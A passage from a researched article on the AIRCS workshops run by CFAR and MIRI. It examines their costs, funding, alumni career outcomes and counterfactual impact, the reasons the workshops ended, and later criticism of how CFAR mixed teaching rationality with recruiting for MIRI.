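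Including salaries roughly doubles the cost per place. CFAR's $217,000 of staff time in 2018 works out at about $1,800 for each of the 120 AIRCS places. Adding the direct cost brings the total to roughly $3,600 per place, or $54,000 for a workshop of 15 people. A complete figure would also include the time of MIRI's researchers and a share of the house. Calculating it would require knowing how many researchers MIRI lent, for how long, and what the house cost to run each year.

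Which figure to use depends on the decision. CFAR left salaries and the upkeep of the house out of its own program figures because it would have paid for them even if it had run one fewer workshop. Leaving them out is right when deciding whether to add another workshop to a series. But giving up AIRCS altogether would have freed a third of CFAR's staff time for something else, and the direct cost doesn't account for that time.

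The workshops were a fairly small expense for MIRI. In 2018, all its conferences and meetings made up about 7.5% of its spending, while salaries and benefits made up more than 60%. Its total spending grew from $2.1 million in 2017 to $6.1 million in 2019, mostly for reasons other than the workshops.

### Where the money came from

MIRI said in its 2018 fundraiser that donors to its 2017 fundraiser had given more than it expected, so it had spent more on the AIRCS workshops, among other things. It estimated its total spending for 2018 at about $3.5 million, a level it hadn't expected to reach until 2019.

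Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was a major funder of both organizations. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it recommended a general support grant to MIRI in February 2019, which came to $2,652,500 over two years. That total includes money Open Philanthropy added in November 2019, when MIRI had already run most of its AIRCS workshops. Open Philanthropy listed a summer fellows program and computer scientist workshops among MIRI's planned activities, along with alignment research and internships, but MIRI could decide how much of the grant to spend on each.

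The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants with money from donors interested in effective altruism, gave smaller amounts to CFAR and MIRI. Its *April 2019* (2019) records unrestricted grants of $150,000 to CFAR, the largest of that round's 21 grants, and $50,000 to MIRI. The fund later recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, which an anonymous donor paid.

The table lists the main grants from the period. Timelines Wiki is the source for Open Philanthropy's grant to CFAR.

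| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 | October 2017 | General support over three years |
| Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $1,000,000 | January 2018 | General support over two years |
| BERI | CFAR | About $1.1 million | 2018 | General support, including $800,000 for the house |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2,652,500 | February 2019 | General support over two years |
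| Long-Term Future Fund | CFAR | $150,000 | March 2019 | Unrestricted |
| Long-Term Future Fund | MIRI | $50,000 | March 2019 | Unrestricted |

None of these grants was specifically for AIRCS or the summer program, and most of the money went to research, salaries, the house and other programs. Adding them up would therefore greatly overstate what funders spent on the workshops. Open Philanthropy did sometimes pay for a particular project, such as when it gave MIRI a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety.

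By the end of 2019, CFAR was in a weaker financial position than MIRI. CFAR had enough money for about 12 months, including the reimbursements it expected from MIRI, and generally aimed for 18. MIRI had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly 16 months at its planned rate of spending. Open Philanthropy had given CFAR about $500,000 a year since 2016, but had decided to end its general support and was recommending a final grant of $375,000 for 2020. CFAR warned that it would need new funders to avoid major cutbacks.

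### What funders thought of the workshops

When Open Philanthropy made its 2019 grant to MIRI, it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages of supporting MIRI much as it had before, and set the amount by combining the judgments of its committee for effective altruism support. It didn't give a separate verdict on the workshops, so the grant is evidence that the committee thought MIRI as a whole was worth funding, but little evidence of what it thought of AIRCS.

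In explaining the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to MIRI and CFAR, Oliver Habryka wrote that he was "quite positive" about the AIRCS workshops for programmers and excited about developing a new curriculum. He thought the workshops could focus almost entirely on epistemic rationality, or forming accurate beliefs, whereas CFAR's staff had been moving toward personal productivity. He cared more about accurate beliefs than productivity because, as Salamon also argued, the case for AI risk was hard to test by experiment.

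But Habryka didn't think AIRCS was a strong reason to donate to CFAR. He expected MIRI to pay for the workshops in any case, so a donation would make more difference to CFAR's mainline workshops. MIRI's finances support this, since it ended 2018 with net assets of $8.9 million, many times what it could have been spending on AIRCS. Extra donations had led MIRI to spend more on the workshops in 2018, but by 2019 it could easily have afforded them without a small grant.

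AIRCS still needed CFAR to provide instructors, and Habryka worried about CFAR's survival. CFAR hadn't held a fundraiser in the fall of 2018 because it first wanted to investigate mistakes it had made over its panel for handling community disputes. He thought that without a grant it might have to let go of many of its staff. He also had doubts about CFAR's future because its founders and many other early employees had left or become less involved. After talking to Salamon, he was less certain that she had done so.

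Habryka disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because LessWrong, which he ran, received operational support from CFAR. He said he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of the organization, but was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals because he worked in the same building. His detailed public doubts about CFAR make his praise for the workshops more credible, but he was still close to the organization.

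A review of AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum, covering 2019, was also favorable. The reviewer considered AIRCS very valuable as a way for technically talented people to enter the field, since a shortage of such people seemed to be one of the field's main bottlenecks. The reviewer had no first-hand experience of the workshops and relied partly on MIRI and other organizations having hired people from them.

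The same reviewer was uneasy about MIRI's secrecy and didn't think donors should fund an organization just because it claimed to be doing good work. Anyone who liked the workshops but doubted the research faced a problem, because a general donation to MIRI supported both. Giving to CFAR instead didn't entirely avoid it. In its year-end update, CFAR told potential donors that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who considered this research low-value should lower their estimate of CFAR.

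## How many alumni went on to AI safety work, and how much the workshops contributed

CFAR published two counts of AIRCS alumni who had gone into AI safety work, both in 2019. In August it reported that eight had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since the first workshop 18 months earlier. Roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role in the change. Several other alumni had started internships.

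By December the count was 12, but CFAR was now using a slightly different definition, which included internships and covered only technical safety research, meaning research on alignment itself. CFAR thought AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases. MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, and others had accepted positions at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the research nonprofit Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. Three of the 12 no longer worked as alignment researchers; two had been interns and one had left a full-time job.

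Most of the growth in these figures over four months, from eight people to 12 and from about four cases of influence to nine, could come from the definitions. Adding August's "several" internships to its eight jobs already comes close to 12. The December count of influence also required only a non-trivial role, a lower bar than the substantial role counted in August. And the alumni described the workshops' influence themselves in August, while CFAR gave its own judgment in December.

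In the December update, CFAR also listed 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops seemed to have played a non-trivial role in the careers of at least 15.

This result covers every kind of workshop CFAR had run, not just AIRCS, which was less than two years old. Having attended a workshop also doesn't mean that the workshop came before the job. Edward Kmett, for example, was already working with MIRI when he attended AIRCS workshops. The 15 careers are therefore more informative than the 38 attendances. But subtracting the nine AIRCS cases from the 15 wouldn't show how many came from CFAR's other programs, because some of those nine people may have left the field or worked outside the five organizations.

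### What share of participants this was

Neither organization seems to have published a placement rate for AIRCS, but the counts allow an estimate. By the end of 2019 there had been 15 to 17 workshops, with 15 to 20 participants each:

15 × 15 = 225 places, and 12 ÷ 225 ≈ 5.3%

17 × 20 = 340 places, and 12 ÷ 340 ≈ 3.5%

Roughly 4 to 5% of places led to a job or internship in technical safety research, or about 3 to 4% counting only the nine cases in which CFAR saw some influence.

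These are rates per place, and the rate per person must have been higher because some people came more than once. If a fifth of 240 places went to returning participants, 192 people took part, and 12 of them would be about 6%. Fewer still could have changed careers, since at least one participant at Arthur Milchior's workshop was already doing a PhD related to AI safety.

The count was also taken early. If the workshops were spread evenly between February 2018 and December 2019, the average participant had only about 11 months to find a job by the end of that period, and someone who had to finish a degree first would hardly have had time. CFAR expected more alumni to enter the field eventually, because similar programs had often taken a couple of years to show effects. The final rate could therefore be a good deal higher than 5%, but no later count seems to be public.

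CFAR guessed that about half of its total impact came from effects other than career changes, such as helping people reason about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) or introducing them to each other. It admitted that it had less legible evidence for these effects, and nobody outside CFAR could check the guess.

At the previous section's estimate of $3,600 per AIRCS place, including CFAR's staff time, 16 workshops of 15 people cost about $864,000, or roughly $72,000 for each of the 12 jobs and internships. That would be cheap for a researcher who spent a whole career on alignment and would otherwise have done something else, but expensive for an intern who was going to apply to MIRI anyway.

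### What is known about the summer fellows

CFAR and MIRI don't seem to have published a similar count for the summer program. The best evidence is a set of case studies (CFAR, 2017) that includes three fellows from the first program in 2015.

Scott Garrabrant was a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, with a year left in his doctorate. He had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. At the program he met people who made him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time of year. He finished his PhD in five months and joined MIRI in December 2015. He thought that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken the postdoc instead.

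This mattered to MIRI because Garrabrant was primarily responsible for its work on logical induction, which Soares called its most important research result of the previous five years. But in the scenario Garrabrant thought most likely, the work would have happened without the program, about six months later.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a graduate student in logic at Berkeley who was interested in AI safety but assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. At the program he realized that he didn't have to wait for anyone's permission. He became a research associate at MIRI, where he assisted with Garrabrant's research and helped prepare papers. A few weeks among the field's researchers could plausibly have corrected his mistaken belief about what the field required.

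Eric Bruylant had read a lot about AI safety and had ambitious ideas for doing good. While he was in the Bay Area for the program, Alexei Andreev told him about Arbital, a startup Andreev had co-founded that was building a website for discussing complicated subjects such as existential risk. Bruylant joined Arbital in early 2016 to build its user community. He thought he probably wouldn't have developed the skills and contacts he needed without the program. His job was related to existential risk but wasn't technical safety research, so it wouldn't have counted in the AIRCS figures.

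All three were interested in AI safety before they arrived. CFAR chose them because they had gone on to do relevant work, so we can't use their cases to estimate the success rate among the 2015 fellows. The cases do show some specific ways a few weeks could change somebody's plans.

MIRI's hiring announcements provide limited evidence of the workshops' contribution. MIRI (2019) announced in December 2019 that it had hired five new research staff and that a sixth would start in February. These may not be the six AIRCS graduates in CFAR's count, which went back to the start of the series. In its fundraiser, MIRI described the earlier jobs and degrees of several new hires, but not any workshops they had attended. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had posted at the 2018 summer program's writing day, but MIRI noted that he had also been an intern at OpenAI, so the program wasn't his only route into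 the field.

### Where some alumni are now

Neither organization appears to have released a full list of alumni and their current jobs, which would be the natural way to check these accounts. AI Watch, Issa Rice's directory of people and organizations in AI safety, lists more than 9,000 positions but doesn't record who attended which workshop, so it can only be used to trace people whose attendance is known from elsewhere.

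Several of the summer fellows stayed in the field for years. When Rice last updated AI Watch, in June 2024, it still associated Garrabrant with MIRI's work on embedded agency. By 2025 Hubinger was leading a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who posted at the 2019 writing day, later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027* in April 2025.

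Benson-Tilsen stayed with MIRI for years, but by 2025 he was running the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technologies that would let parents influence their children's genes. A count of alumni in AI safety would have included him in 2017 but might not have in 2025, despite the years of alignment research he did in between.

Two people known to have been at AIRCS already had established careers when they came. By 2025, David Dalrymple, who gave the talk about simulating a worm's nervous system, was directing a research program on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety at ARIA, a British government funding agency. Kmett has moved into AI hardware. Neither has publicly credited AIRCS with his later job. Dalrymple, Hubinger and Kokotajlo can be traced because they became prominent, so their success is a poor guide to what happened to everyone else.

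### How CFAR judged its own influence

CFAR had thought about causation more carefully than its brief figures for AIRCS suggest. For an impact report (CFAR, 2017), it surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and June 2017. Staff read each person's answers and counted the person only if they were now on a high-impact path, that path was substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 (about 18%) met all three conditions. This category was much broader than safety research. It included 32 people who qualified mainly through donations and 28 others who had taken concrete steps toward technical AI safety but had no job in it yet.

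CFAR also interviewed some of its most successful alumni for 20 minutes each. The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing if you had never encountered CFAR. People tend to say yes out of politeness when asked whether a workshop helped them, so it was clever to ask a question to which the self-flattering answer is that they would have done something valuable anyway. Interviewers also asked about other influences so that alumni would not exaggerate CFAR's.

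CFAR completed profiles of 22 people from a list of 29 alumni and sent each person their profile to check. It left out five people because CFAR didn't seem to have affected their paths much. Staff then estimated what share of the increase in each person's expected impact was due to CFAR, from 0% to 100%. They found this share easier to estimate than the person's total impact.

CFAR rated each person's increase in impact on a scale from 0.1 to 10 and compared its special AI programs, including the summer program, with its mainline workshops. By these ratings, the AI programs produced 3.7 times as much impact per participant if every program a person had attended got full credit, and 2.9 times as much if only the first one did. CFAR reported the average, 3.3. Of nine profiled alumni doing technical safety work, four said that an AI program had been the most influential part of their involvement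 with CFAR, although only about one in nine of its programs focused on AI.

Selection could explain much of this difference. In the same data, 32% of people who had been involved with effective altruism or the rationality community before CFAR met the three conditions, compared with 14% of the others, a rate 2.3 times as high. The AI programs attracted people who already cared about AI, so they would probably have looked better than mainline workshops even if they had taught the same things. The 2.3 can't be subtracted from the 3.3 to find the effect of the programs, because the two figures measure different quantities.

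Roughly half of the alumni didn't fill in the survey, and many who did gave few details. CFAR also pointed out that because it interviewed only successful people, it could miss anyone who would have done something better without CFAR. This is a real possibility for a program that encouraged mathematicians to leave or hurry through their degrees.

It isn't clear how much of this method CFAR used for the nine AIRCS cases. In December 2019 CFAR promised to explain its estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data", but it doesn't appear to have released one. It admitted that neither its staff nor participants were very good at predicting what would have happened if the two had never met. It planned to hire someone to help collect and analyze data, and to set up an outside advisory board that would publish reviews of CFAR's progress.

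### How much of a career a workshop can claim

A "non-trivial causal role" could mean anything from a useful conversation to a complete change of plans. Some of CFAR's earlier case studies are more precise because people estimated probabilities. Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 after attending a CFAR workshop where she thought hard about her career. She estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined without it. Patrick LaVictoire, another MIRI researcher, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, but warned that he didn't expect to be good at such estimates.

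LaVictoire's numbers imply that CFAR deserves about half the credit. In 100 worlds with CFAR, he joins MIRI in 60 of them, and in 30 of those he would have joined anyway. Since he did join, there is about a 50% chance that CFAR made the difference. (This assumes that CFAR never puts anyone off.)

Neither of them attended AIRCS, but their answers show how far apart nine cases of influence and nine extra researchers might be. If AIRCS deserved between 10% and 50% of the credit for each of its nine cases:

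9 × 10% = 0.9 extra careers

9 × 50% = 4.5 extra careers

The cost per extra career would then be between $190,000 and $960,000, not $96,000. Nobody has shown that the AIRCS alumni were similar to Taylor or LaVictoire, and if someone had never heard of alignment before, the workshop might deserve nearly all the credit for their career in the field. But such people seem to have been rare among CFAR's successes. Of the people CFAR profiled in 2017, 12 were working directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about the topic before they first attended, and for eight of them it was already a major focus.

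The workshops' contribution is particularly hard to judge for the six people MIRI hired, because MIRI used AIRCS as a stage in its hiring. If Milchior had got the internship he applied for, CFAR would presumably have counted him as an AIRCS graduate with a position in technical safety research. Yet he had applied to MIRI before being invited to the workshop, and MIRI could have hired him after a few ordinary interviews. For people like him, the workshop mainly helped MIRI decide whether to hire them, which was useful to MIRI but didn't add anyone to the field.

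How much the workshops contributed also depends on whether MIRI would otherwise have hired someone equally good for the same job. According to CFAR's case studies, Soares believed that between 2013 and 2016, if one of MIRI's researchers hadn't joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team rather than a different researcher.

The same was probably true when AIRCS was running. MIRI had money for more staff and was hiring fewer engineers than Shlegeris had expected, so an AIRCS graduate who took a job there probably wasn't displacing anyone nearly as suitable. This strengthens the case for counting the six hires, if they wouldn't have applied on their own. The assumption is less safe for graduates who went to OpenAI, which was better known among programmers and presumably had more applicants.

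### Open Philanthropy's survey

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people what had led them to work on problems affecting the long-term future, including risks from AI. Unlike CFAR's survey, this one started with people doing promising work and looked back at what had influenced them. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, chosen with the help of advisors in each field, and 217 completed the survey. That response rate of about 90% is high for a survey that probably took three hours, although each person received $200.

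Respondents first listed whatever had most increased their expected impact on the world. Later they rated 34 influences, such as organizations and books, on a scale that included negative effects. The results depended on the question. About a fifth of a sample of 50 people named one of the 34 influences as a top factor in their lives, but picked a different one over it when they saw the whole list. Open Philanthropy suspected that when asked whether an organization had helped them, some people instead answered the easier question of whether they liked it.

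The 34 influences included MIRI and CFAR but not their joint programs. When someone wrote that AIRCS or the summer program had been important, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between the two organizations, as Salamon had recommended. Open Philanthropy placed CFAR in a second tier of influences, which did very well by some measures and less well by others, and attributed this to CFAR's main workshops and its support for AIRCS and the summer program. Fewer than 16 respondents listed CFAR among the top factors in their lives, but answers varied so much that CFAR still ranked fourth on the unweighted version of that measure.

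This is some of the best independent evidence that the programs influenced people, because the organizers neither chose the respondents nor analyzed the answers. The survey doesn't show how many people AIRCS influenced, because Open Philanthropy published no separate figure for it. The survey also came too early to judge AIRCS properly. Open Philanthropy found that people typically took two to four years from first hearing about effective altruism or related ideas to becoming visible to its advisors. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, estimated that most of the effects the survey captured had happened between 2015 and 2018, a period that covers most of the summer programs but only the first year of AIRCS.

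Rose also warned that the respondents were mostly "success stories". Anyone whom a workshop had put off AI safety entirely would not have been invited to take the survey. Even the respondents showed some sign of mixed reactions, reporting negative feelings and effects more often for influences connected with the rationality community than for others. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the figures for individual organizations, but some of the rationalist ones scored well.

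Open Philanthropy let CFAR use its questionnaire for CFAR's own evaluation, and helped it survey people whose careers CFAR thought it might have affected. Open Philanthropy left these people's answers out of its report because they hadn't necessarily met its selection criteria, and CFAR doesn't seem to have published the answers.

### How later programs measured the same thing

Many more programs now train people for careers in AI safety, and some have reported much higher placement rates than AIRCS. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online courses, is a good comparison because it has a baseline. In 2022 it made 342 offers for its second course on AI alignment, and it estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 of these people were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it found, through online searches and a survey, that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time. That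 is 36% of those accepted, compared with 5% at the start.

To judge how much its course had contributed, BlueDot looked at what the 105 newcomers had planned when they applied. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot thought the course had helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. So the people whose careers it thought it had changed made up at most about 6% of all participants.

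This is close to the 3 to 4% of AIRCS places where CFAR saw some influence, even though the headline rates differ by a factor of seven or more. The similarity may be a coincidence. BlueDot waited about two years and counted any work motivated by AI safety, whereas CFAR often waited less than a year and counted only technical research. But BlueDot asked whether people would be in the field at all without the course, which is a much stricter test than whether the workshop played a non-trivial role.

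BlueDot's method has a weakness of its own. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the course and the survey, and drew many people's attention to AI. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety that year even without a course, and some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without the course. Their application forms are useful evidence of what they intended, but people often don't follow through.

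MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, has relied more on surveying its alumni. In one survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it could include both people who saw a 10% chance of that and people who saw a 90% chance. Only 46% of alumni responded. Also, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have found another way into the field.

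AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on research projects in teams, instead commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the estimate least favorable to the camp. The assessor raised a problem that also affects AIRCS: the camp attracted people already interested in AI safety, so those who seemed to make a big step forward may not have needed the camp.

| Program | Evidence about later careers | Basis for judging influence |
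|---|---|---|
| AIRCS | CFAR's counts of jobs and internships | Alumni's reports in August 2019, CFAR's judgment in December |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | Online searches and a survey after about two years | Participants' earlier plans, compared with what they did |
| MATS | Alumni survey with a 46% response rate | Alumni's guesses about what would have happened |
| AI Safety Camp | Commissioned outside assessment | The assessor's estimates |

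None of these programs compared its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, which is typical of the field. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programs, including these three later ones, and found that none had published any comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. CFAR's reporting on AIRCS was thin, but it doesn't look unusually bad next to that of programs with far more money and several more years to learn from. It at least separated the people who got jobs from those CFAR thought it had influenced, and it disclosed that three had left.

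Another problem is that several programs can claim credit for the same person. Chris Clay went through the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine later fellowships and found that 139 of them, more than a fifth, had done at least one other fellowship. If each program counts every alumnus who gets a job, their totals will add up to more people than entered the field. Adding up the successes of AIRCS, the summer program, mainline workshops and MIRI internships would also count some people twice, since AIRCS alumni could have attended the others too. Clay considered the counterfactual question important but didn't know how to answer it with his data.

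The auditor suggested an inexpensive way to estimate the program's effect by comparing people who were barely accepted with people who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be almost equally able and motivated, so any large difference in their later careers would probably come from the program. Organizers could often find out where people worked from public profiles. MIRI and CFAR might have been able to make this comparison for the 2018 summer program, which had far more applicants than places. A comparison for AIRCS would depend on how many applicants the organizers rejected and how close those applicants came to getting in.

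Even then, the numbers would have been so small that luck could have greatly affected the result. Suppose that 12 out of 240 AIRCS participants had found safety jobs, compared with six out of 240 similar people who hadn't attended. Even if the workshops had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. MIRI and CFAR could have got a clearer answer by following both groups for several years, as more people found jobs, or by combining their data with that of other programs.

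## Why the workshops stopped, and the dispute over recruiting

### Two reasons for the end

At the end of 2019, neither organization planned to stop the workshops. CFAR wanted to offer roughly the same mix of workshops in 2020 and keep recruiting alignment researchers, especially for MIRI. Then the pandemic made it impossible to fly people in from around the world to share bedrooms and meals. CFAR did little work with the public for about two years.

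MIRI had discontinued the research programs it had been hiring for. Anna Salamon, who had led AIRCS, said in an October 2021 discussion on the LessWrong forum that this was the main reason the workshops hadn't resumed after Covid vaccines arrived.

MIRI had hinted at this in a December 2020 strategy update. It reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 and had wanted engineers for, and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. Most American adults couldn't get a COVID-19 vaccine until spring 2021, and by the time a residential workshop would have been reasonably safe again, MIRI was losing its reason to pay for one. Without the pandemic, the organizers would probably have held most of the workshops they had planned for 2020, but the series might not have lasted much longer.

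This explanation fits AIRCS better than the summer program, which mainly contributed to MIRI's older Agent Foundations research. The pandemic ruled out a summer program in 2020, but neither organization seems to have explained why the program didn't return later.

Salamon's own doubts may have contributed. She later wrote that she had something of an existential crisis in 2020, partly over her recruiting for MIRI. But in the 2021 discussion she was still interested in running programs like AIRCS if other groups would help with the direct expenses or provide researchers. So the lack of a sponsor seems to have mattered more than any reluctance.

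### How much of CFAR's work was recruiting for MIRI

The discussion began with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a post by the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor (2021). CFAR had once presented Taylor's move to MIRI as an example of its good influence on careers. Her post was mostly about secrecy, fear and mental health problems, including her own, around the two organizations. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before AIRCS existed, so the post isn't evidence about those workshops. But it led others to ask how closely MIRI and CFAR were connected.

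One commenter guessed that CFAR was now about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, but said this could be wrong. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but no longer was. Another reader found her answer misleading, though probably not intentionally, because CFAR had hardly run any public programs since early 2020. Its work in October 2021 was therefore little evidence for or against the criticism.

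Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, wrote that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort and teaching did not go toward bringing people to MIRI. Exceptions included the summer program, and staff at ordinary workshops also looked out for people who might want to get involved with MIRI. He wrote that between 2018 and 2020, AIRCS grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Sabien was leaving CFAR during that period, and he invited people who had stayed to correct him.

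CFAR's own figures allow a rough check. AIRCS ran eight workshops a year of about 4.5 days each, or 36 days, and the summer program averaged 17 days in 2018 and 2019. If these 53 days were half of CFAR's workshop output, as it estimated:

53 ÷ 0.5 = 106 workshop days a year

36 ÷ 106 ≈ 34% for AIRCS

This agrees well with CFAR's estimate that AIRCS took up a third of its staff time.

The commenter's 60% is somewhat higher than CFAR's 50%, but the two are easy to reconcile. If a fifth of the effort in CFAR's other workshops also went into finding people for MIRI, the total would be:

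50% + (20% × 50%) = 60%

The figure could arguably be lower. CFAR's 50% covered recruiting and training for technical safety research in general, and MIRI had hired only six of the AIRCS graduates. If half of the benefit went to other organizations, MIRI's share would be about 25%. However, CFAR had designed AIRCS primarily for MIRI, so 25% probably understates how much of the effort was for MIRI. Nobody seems to have measured the share directly. Still, 60% is a reasonable description of 2018 to 2020, because Salamon, who helped lead CFAR and sat on MIRI's board, agreed with it.

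The evidence for the earlier period is more mixed. CFAR's 2017 impact report supports Sabien, since only about one in nine of the programs it covered focused on AI. But Salamon wrote in a late 2025 fundraising post for CFAR that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk. She said they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or, to a lesser extent, for other safety efforts, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. Sabien was describing how CFAR's staff spent their time, while Salamon was explaining why donors funded it. A workshop with no AI in its curriculum could still have depended on donors who hoped it would produce alignment researchers.

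Some of the disagreement was about a separate question, whether MIRI and CFAR were in effect one organization, with the same ideas and plans and a similar working life. Salamon worked closely with both, but a typical CFAR instructor may not have. CFAR could have spent most of its time recruiting for MIRI even if its staff had little to do with MIRI's researchers.

### Teaching people to reason while recruiting them

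Recruiting conflicts with teaching people to reason, because a recruiter needs participants to reach a particular conclusion and a course in reasoning should leave them free to reach their own. If a programmer came to AIRCS worried about AI, examined the arguments carefully and decided that the risk was negligible, a teacher should be pleased with good reasoning even though the workshop had lost a potential recruit. An instructor who also recruits has an incentive to keep questioning participants only until they agree.

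One LessWrong commenter wrote that CFAR had become, optimistically, a group making people who worked on AI safety more rational or, cynically, one using rationality training to persuade smart people to work on AI safety. A workshop could fit both descriptions, because they differ mainly in how staff would respond to someone who disagreed with them.

CFAR had tried to avoid this problem when it turned towards AI. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR would help people think more rigorously about AI safety instead of promoting existing views of it. The AIRCS curriculum later included approaches that competed with MIRI's, such as Paul Christiano's, and some graduates took jobs elsewhere. This is fairly good evidence that the workshops didn't teach MIRI's research agenda as the only reasonable one.

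It is weaker evidence that they were neutral about AI risk itself. Christiano disagreed with MIRI about how to solve the alignment problem, but both thought it was worth solving, as did the organizations that hired AIRCS graduates for safety work. A better test would be how many participants left less worried about AI risk than when they arrived, and whether the staff considered this a success. Salamon was glad when people found out that AI safety didn't suit them, but someone can be unsuited to a job and still believe it is important. Neither organization appears to have published figures on how participants' beliefs changed.

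The organizers could also say that they had been open about recruiting for MIRI, even with donors. But in its December 2019 update, CFAR admitted that it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals and strategy, even internally. Some people who had extensive contact with CFAR still seriously misunderstood what it was trying to do. CFAR thought its name contributed to the confusion by suggesting an attempt to make the whole population more rational, when its aim was to spread particular habits of reasoning among a particular set of people. It was considering a new name.

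Salamon's later account makes the defense of openness less convincing. In the 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, she recalled feeling that whenever someone publicly suggested a better way to run the organization, she had to change her plans, argue back, or prevent similar criticism, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. So a participant could have known that MIRI was hiring without knowing much about how staff made decisions or whom they considered promising.

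### Salamon's later reflections

Salamon had made a more serious admission in the 2021 discussion, where she wrote that she had manipulated CFAR's staff by telling different people different stories about how their work would help save the world, and adjusting the stories to their reactions. She said she hadn't told them anything she believed to be false, but had chosen what to say in a more manipulative way than she let on. She had also hoarded information to keep more control over CFAR's plans. She still guessed that well-informed observers would rank CFAR among the less corrupt half of nonprofits of its size and age. Her admission was about staff, not workshop participants, though some of those staff were teaching participants to think for themselves.

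She wrote about a related problem in her 2022 essay "Narrative Syncing". In a footnote to its September 2025 announcement of new workshops, CFAR linked the essay to her worry that too much of her work, including recruiting for MIRI, had been about getting many people to adopt the same story.

Narrative syncing is saying something mainly to coordinate a group, not to share information. If children agree that the sand is lava, a child who objects that it's only sand spoils the game. Salamon thought something similar happened at start-ups, where employees feel pressure to say that the company's plan will succeed, although they might not bet on it. One sign of it is that people discourage disagreement because it would make coordination harder, whether or not the statement is true. The danger is that a newcomer mistakes such a statement for a sincere prediction.

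In the essay's main example, which could easily have happened at AIRCS, a newcomer called Alec asks Salamon what career he should choose to help with AI risk. If she says she isn't sure and encourages him to work it out himself, he wonders why he signed up. If she names a field, such as machine learning, he may take it as an instruction from the group. In a third version, she explains that the group deliberately has no approved answer and wants people to develop their own understanding of the risk.

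Several readers thought she had misjudged Alec. One said a computer scientist who had just learned about AI risk would naturally ask someone experienced for advice, and might have no interest in fitting in. It would also help him to hear that nobody knew the answer, even after years of research, whereas "I'm not sure" could sound like a refusal to help. The AIRCS staff may have kept their advice to Arthur Milchior vague partly to avoid giving orders, but he had come for information.

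In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon argued that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems such as AI risk. In CFAR's 2025 fundraising post, she gave a more personal explanation for some of what went wrong. She wrote that she had been scared about AI all the time and had treated the workshops partly as a way to make progress on it. She paid most attention to guests who might donate, help spread CFAR's culture, or do good safety work, which for her meant being good at mathematics or computer science and "thinking in MIRI-ish ways". She was too tired to take much interest in people with other skills, and she thought this had also made CFAR's alumni community narrower.

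This is a stronger criticism than the 60% figure, because CFAR could have spent half its time recruiting and still listened carefully to everyone who came. Salamon believed that she and many of her colleagues often hadn't, although some had. She was describing CFAR's workshops in general and didn't say how far the criticism applied to AIRCS, where recruiting was an explicit purpose.

Sabien was harsher in comments on the September 2025 announcement, where he advised people not to attend the new workshops. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without telling the participants, and had little confidence that this had changed. He thought that for more than 95% of participants, this had not been a problem. He didn't name anyone or describe specific incidents, which makes the accusation hard to assess, as another commenter pointed out. Other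 former instructors, including Adam Scholl, publicly welcomed CFAR's return.

### What came after AIRCS

In a 2023 notice on the AIRCS web page, MIRI left open the possibility of more workshops, but it then changed direction again. In 2024 a member of its communications team said that MIRI had shifted from mainly technical alignment research to communications and policy, and was doing much less alignment research. MIRI therefore had even less need for a workshop to find programmers.

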